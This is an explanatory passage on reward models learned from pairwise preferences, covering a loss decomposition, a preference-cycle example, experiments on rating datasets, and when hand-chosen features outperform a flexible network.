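Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer one response to another. A representation φ is the set of features that the reward can use, and *p*φ is the average of *p* over all pairs that look the same through those features. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward's prediction error exceeds that of someone who knows every *p* exactly. With KL standing for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Dong and colleagues proved that

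excess loss = average KL(*p*, *p*φ) + average KL(*p*φ, the reward's prediction)

The first term is the information the representation discards. The second is the remaining disagreement between the single score and the raters' pooled preferences given only the features.

In their example of a cycle, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen if a third of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. To predict these shares, A's reward would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and so would C's over A's. Those differences add up to 2.08, but the differences around a loop must add up to zero. A single reward fits these preferences best when it is equal for all three responses, which predicts an even split for each pair.

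Suppose A and C have the same value of the first feature but differ in a second. For each representation, the table gives the best reward's loss per comparison of two different responses.

| Representation | Information discarded | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the first feature, the pooled preferences look like even splits. For example, two-thirds prefer A to B but only a third prefer C to B, and these average to one half. Adding the second feature reveals the cycle, so all the loss moves from the first column to the second and the total stays the same.

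Dong and colleagues also prove lower limits for the two terms. As the representation gets richer, the limit on discarded information falls and the limit on disagreement rises. They tested this on people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They represented each item with a pretrained text encoder, varied how much of that representation the reward could use, and gave all items that looked alike the same score. As the representation grew, the discarded-information term fell and the disagreement term rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, though for MT-Bench they say only that it "may be" lowest there.

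A richer representation that keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one can reproduce every reward the simpler one allows, so the extra features don't make the best possible reward worse. If the final scoring function is unrestricted and training finds the best fit, the total can't rise. The intermediate minimum must have another cause, such as imperfect training. In the tests based on direct preference optimisation, Dong and colleagues averaged a fixed model's scores within each group instead of refitting them, so the total could rise with size. The tests on real data also measured fit to the whole data set, so they don't show which size would best predict new choices.

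Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and the score together doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two terms. In a simulation that repeatedly shifted the data towards high-scoring responses, the total loss grew over ten rounds.

None of this justifies giving a single owner's reward fewer features. If the owner's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a stable reward, there are no cycles, and a rich enough representation brings both terms to zero with unlimited data. An owner whose standards change between comparisons could produce cycles, and the split would then apply to that owner too. For a group, personal rewards can remove the conflict. In the three-response example, a separate reward for each third of the raters would fit everyone's ranking.

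### Which conditions favour which form?

The number of comparisons matters most when the features are nearly right. Suppose a reward with three features has a squared error of 3/*n* after *n* comparisons, plus a constant 0.01 from a missing feature. A flexible reward that behaves like a weighted sum of 300 general features has an error of 300/*n* and no constant term. After 1,000 comparisons, the errors are 0.013 and 0.3, so the three-feature reward is far more accurate. The flexible reward overtakes it at about 30,000 comparisons, or at about 3,000 if the missing feature adds 0.1 instead of 0.01. These numbers are only illustrative, since real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but they show why missing features should concern a designer more than the number of features.

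A flexible reward needs varied preference data as well as a large amount of it. A network trained on thirty thousand answers about full cups will still make predictions about empty ones, with no data to support them. If the data can't include both, a designer who knows that tilt matters only for full cups can put that knowledge into a feature.

The number of raters affects the choice. A single owner who will answer 20 questions can provide enough data to estimate a few weights but not to train a whole network, whereas a large group can provide enough to train shared features. If the system must use the same scores for everyone, a more flexible reward can capture more of what the group agrees on, but it can't resolve their disagreements.

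Features have the clearest advantage when new situations differ from the training situations in a way the designer anticipated. A formula for distance from the laptop remains correct when someone moves the laptop, even if it never moved during training, whereas a network may have learned to avoid the part of the desk where the laptop used to be. A short list of features could also fail in the new position if it relied on a spurious one, such as the arm's speed.
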